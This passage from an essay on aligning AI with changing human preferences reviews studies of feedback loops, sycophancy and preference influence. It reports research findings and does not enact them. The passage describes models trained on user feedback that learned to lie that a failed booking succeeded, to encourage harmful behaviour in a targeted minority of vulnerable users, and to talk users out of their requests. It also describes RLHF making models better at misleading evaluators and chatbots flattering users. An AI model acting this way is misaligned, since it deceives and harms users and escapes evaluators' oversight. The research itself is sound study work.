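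Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. It then excludes any policy that another beats by one set of preferences without doing worse by the rest. For Bob, only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this as a sign that robustness alone makes alignment trivial, and that developers need further assumptions about how to evaluate a change of preference. ParetoUD also cannot choose between A and B. It allows both, because each is better than inaction by either set of preferences.

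These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also leave out preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to learn to enjoy opera. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding these, which would sometimes show that a person wants a change in their preferences. This would help less if the system could also influence that wish.

Current methods implicitly choose among these objectives. Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when its flattery or authoritative tone may already have influenced them.

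### What happens with people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a system that learns a bias from people can pass it on to others. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers then classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad".

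Next, 50 new people judged the faces, then saw the network's answer to each array and could change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, 49.9% of their answers were "more sad". This rose to an average of 56.3% while they worked with the network, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, so copying cannot explain the increase. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead of the network's, showed no reliable change.

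The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If the pictures don't help predict the label, always guessing the more common one is the most accurate strategy. A reward model can avoid this mistake by recording a 53% preference as 53%. But if a system always offers the option with the higher score, it will still offer the slightly preferred option every time.

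Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from six photographs of men and women of different races. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

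The influence can also make people more accurate. In a task with moving dots, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. They said this algorithm influenced them more than a biased one did, although the measured effects were equally large.

These experiments used real people, but the researchers never retrained the network on the people it had influenced or tested whether the effects lasted. The tasks with sad faces and moving dots also had correct answers, so we can call one influence a bias and the other an improvement. If a system shifts someone's preference from tea to coffee, there is no correct answer to compare it with.

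A study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, measured something closer to the preferences that developers collect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which people who received sycophantic answers felt more in the right (by an estimated 1.06 on the rating scale) and were less willing to repair a conflict (by 0.51). They also rated the answers as better (by 0.38) and were more likely to say they would return (by 0.51). *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* says the same research found such answers to be common in leading public models.

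A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore reward the answers that made people less willing to reconcile. The experiment shows this incentive, but it measured only one exchange between a person and a chatbot, so it doesn't show what repeated training would do. We also can't tell whether people's underlying preferences changed. Someone who feels more certain of being right may want to be on good terms with a friend as much as before, but think the friend should apologise.

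### What happens with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the reactions of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

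In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

Real users probably would not all reward such advice, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. The problem would barely show in an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in models trained only on users who rewarded harmful replies.

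Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped only partly. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

Most of these results show a system exploiting feedback without changing anyone's preferences. For example, a user who is falsely told that a flight has been booked still wants the same flight. The closest case to a preference change involved simulated users who were undecided about a risky action, such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, more users went ahead, and their good short-term experience raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues themselves call this setup unrealistic.

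The researchers did not experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of people would give similar feedback, an assumption that is plausible but that they did not test. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid annotators have some protection that users lack, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer and cannot tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses.

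### What choice blindness adds

Unlike these studies, choice blindness experiments tell people what they themselves preferred, and some of the resulting shifts in political attitudes were still present a week later. The experiments therefore support one link in the loop, in which a false report of a preference changes the preference. They do not show that deployed systems give people such reports, or that people would believe them.

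When a music service misjudges someone's taste, it has usually inferred too much from too little evidence. A message such as "Because you love jazz" rarely states the opposite of what the person has just said. People may also find it easier to doubt a message from a company than a mark on their own questionnaire. But a service can repeat its mistake every day for years, whereas the experimenters gave false feedback on each answer only once.

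Wu argues that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, and that the same mechanism operates when annotators label data. But Wu's experiment did not measure whether annotators' later choices changed. Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving some users of a real service an accurate summary of their tastes, others a summary with one false entry, and others no summary. They could then compare what each group chose with no summary on the screen.

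### Which preferences should a system serve?

Preferences can be useful evidence without being stable. People usually know things about their own lives that no developer does, and even an unreliable answer may reflect some of that knowledge. Following their preferences also respects their right to decide how to live, including the right to make mistakes. Anyone who overrules them has to rely on somebody else's judgement, which may be no more stable. These are strong reasons to ask people what they want, but they don't settle what a system should do when its own actions will change the answer.

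One response is to keep preferences as the target and model how they change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that data from the same people over time can show whether and how their moral preferences change. To tell a change of mind from noise, a developer would need several answers from each person on each occasion. A comparison group that doesn't use the system would help separate the system's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. Such a model could predict that offering B will change the man's values to 4 and 9, but the developer would still need some other basis for deciding whether to offer it.

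Another response is to serve considered preferences instead of immediate ones. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may hope someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host could safely refill it.

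In their model, a person scrolling through posts has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each post, system 2 wants another with probability q. But with probability p the post appeals to system 1, and the person carries on regardless. A post that system 2 still wants is worth v on average, and every post uses time worth W. If the person keeps scrolling whenever system 2 wants more, the average session contains

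1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts. The first term counts posts that system 2 wanted, and the second counts the rest. The session's average value to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. If q = 0.8 and p = 0.8, the person reads nine posts on average, five of them wanted, and the session is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If q = 0.875 and p = 0.5, they also read nine posts, but eight are wanted and the session is worth 8 − 1 = 7. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish these cases. Raising p to 0.9 in the first case lengthens the average session to 14 posts but lowers its value to −4. A person who foresees this will stop visiting, so engagement can rise steadily until the user quits.

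The model shows that a well-meaning platform can harm users by treating what they do as what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues define system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, so the model doesn't show that system 2 is always right. Some people plan to read improving books and are glad that they watched a film instead. A platform would also have to find out what people want on reflection, and their answers could depend on how it asked.

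Two considered preferences can also conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If she is just hungry, her earlier request is arguably the considered one. But she may have thought it over and decided that the pleasure is worth the risk. If the assistant had spent months soothing her worries about her health, her new decision would be harder to trust, even if she had thought about it carefully.

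Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that serving better-informed preferences is a partial solution. It works when a person changes their mind because they have learned something. It works less well when their preferences drift, when they choose a new way of life, or when they come to want less because less is available to them, since the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

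Tan and colleagues propose that the target should be norms suited to the system's role, instead of preferences. On their view, much of RLHF already works this way. An annotator who says which response is more helpful is applying a standard of helpfulness, so her label is evidence about that standard, and she need not want either response for herself. They think optimising a learned reward is reasonable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can readily weigh cost against comfort. For a general assistant that works with someone for years, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, which would admit uncertainty about what the person values, leave hard choices to them, allow their values to change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on their behalf.

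This better explains what is wrong with converting Bob, because a good assistant does not make people easier to please in order to raise its own score. But the account relies heavily on words such as "manipulate", and people who disagree about whether an influence is legitimate will disagree about whether it breaks the norm. Tan and colleagues leave the norms for society to decide, which requires collecting human judgements that may also vary with the question. Norms can also be paternalistic. An assistant that follows a rule about healthy eating may refuse a request that Alice has every right to make.

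The two approaches conflict less if a system treats preferences as evidence and norms govern how it may use and influence them. In the example of A and B, an assistant could tell the man that he would enjoy A more today but might come to prefer B, and let him choose. This respects his judgement better than deciding for him, although he might refuse a change he would later have been glad of. The forecast could also influence him, just as "Because you love jazz" could influence the listener, so the assistant should have good evidence for the 9 before mentioning it.
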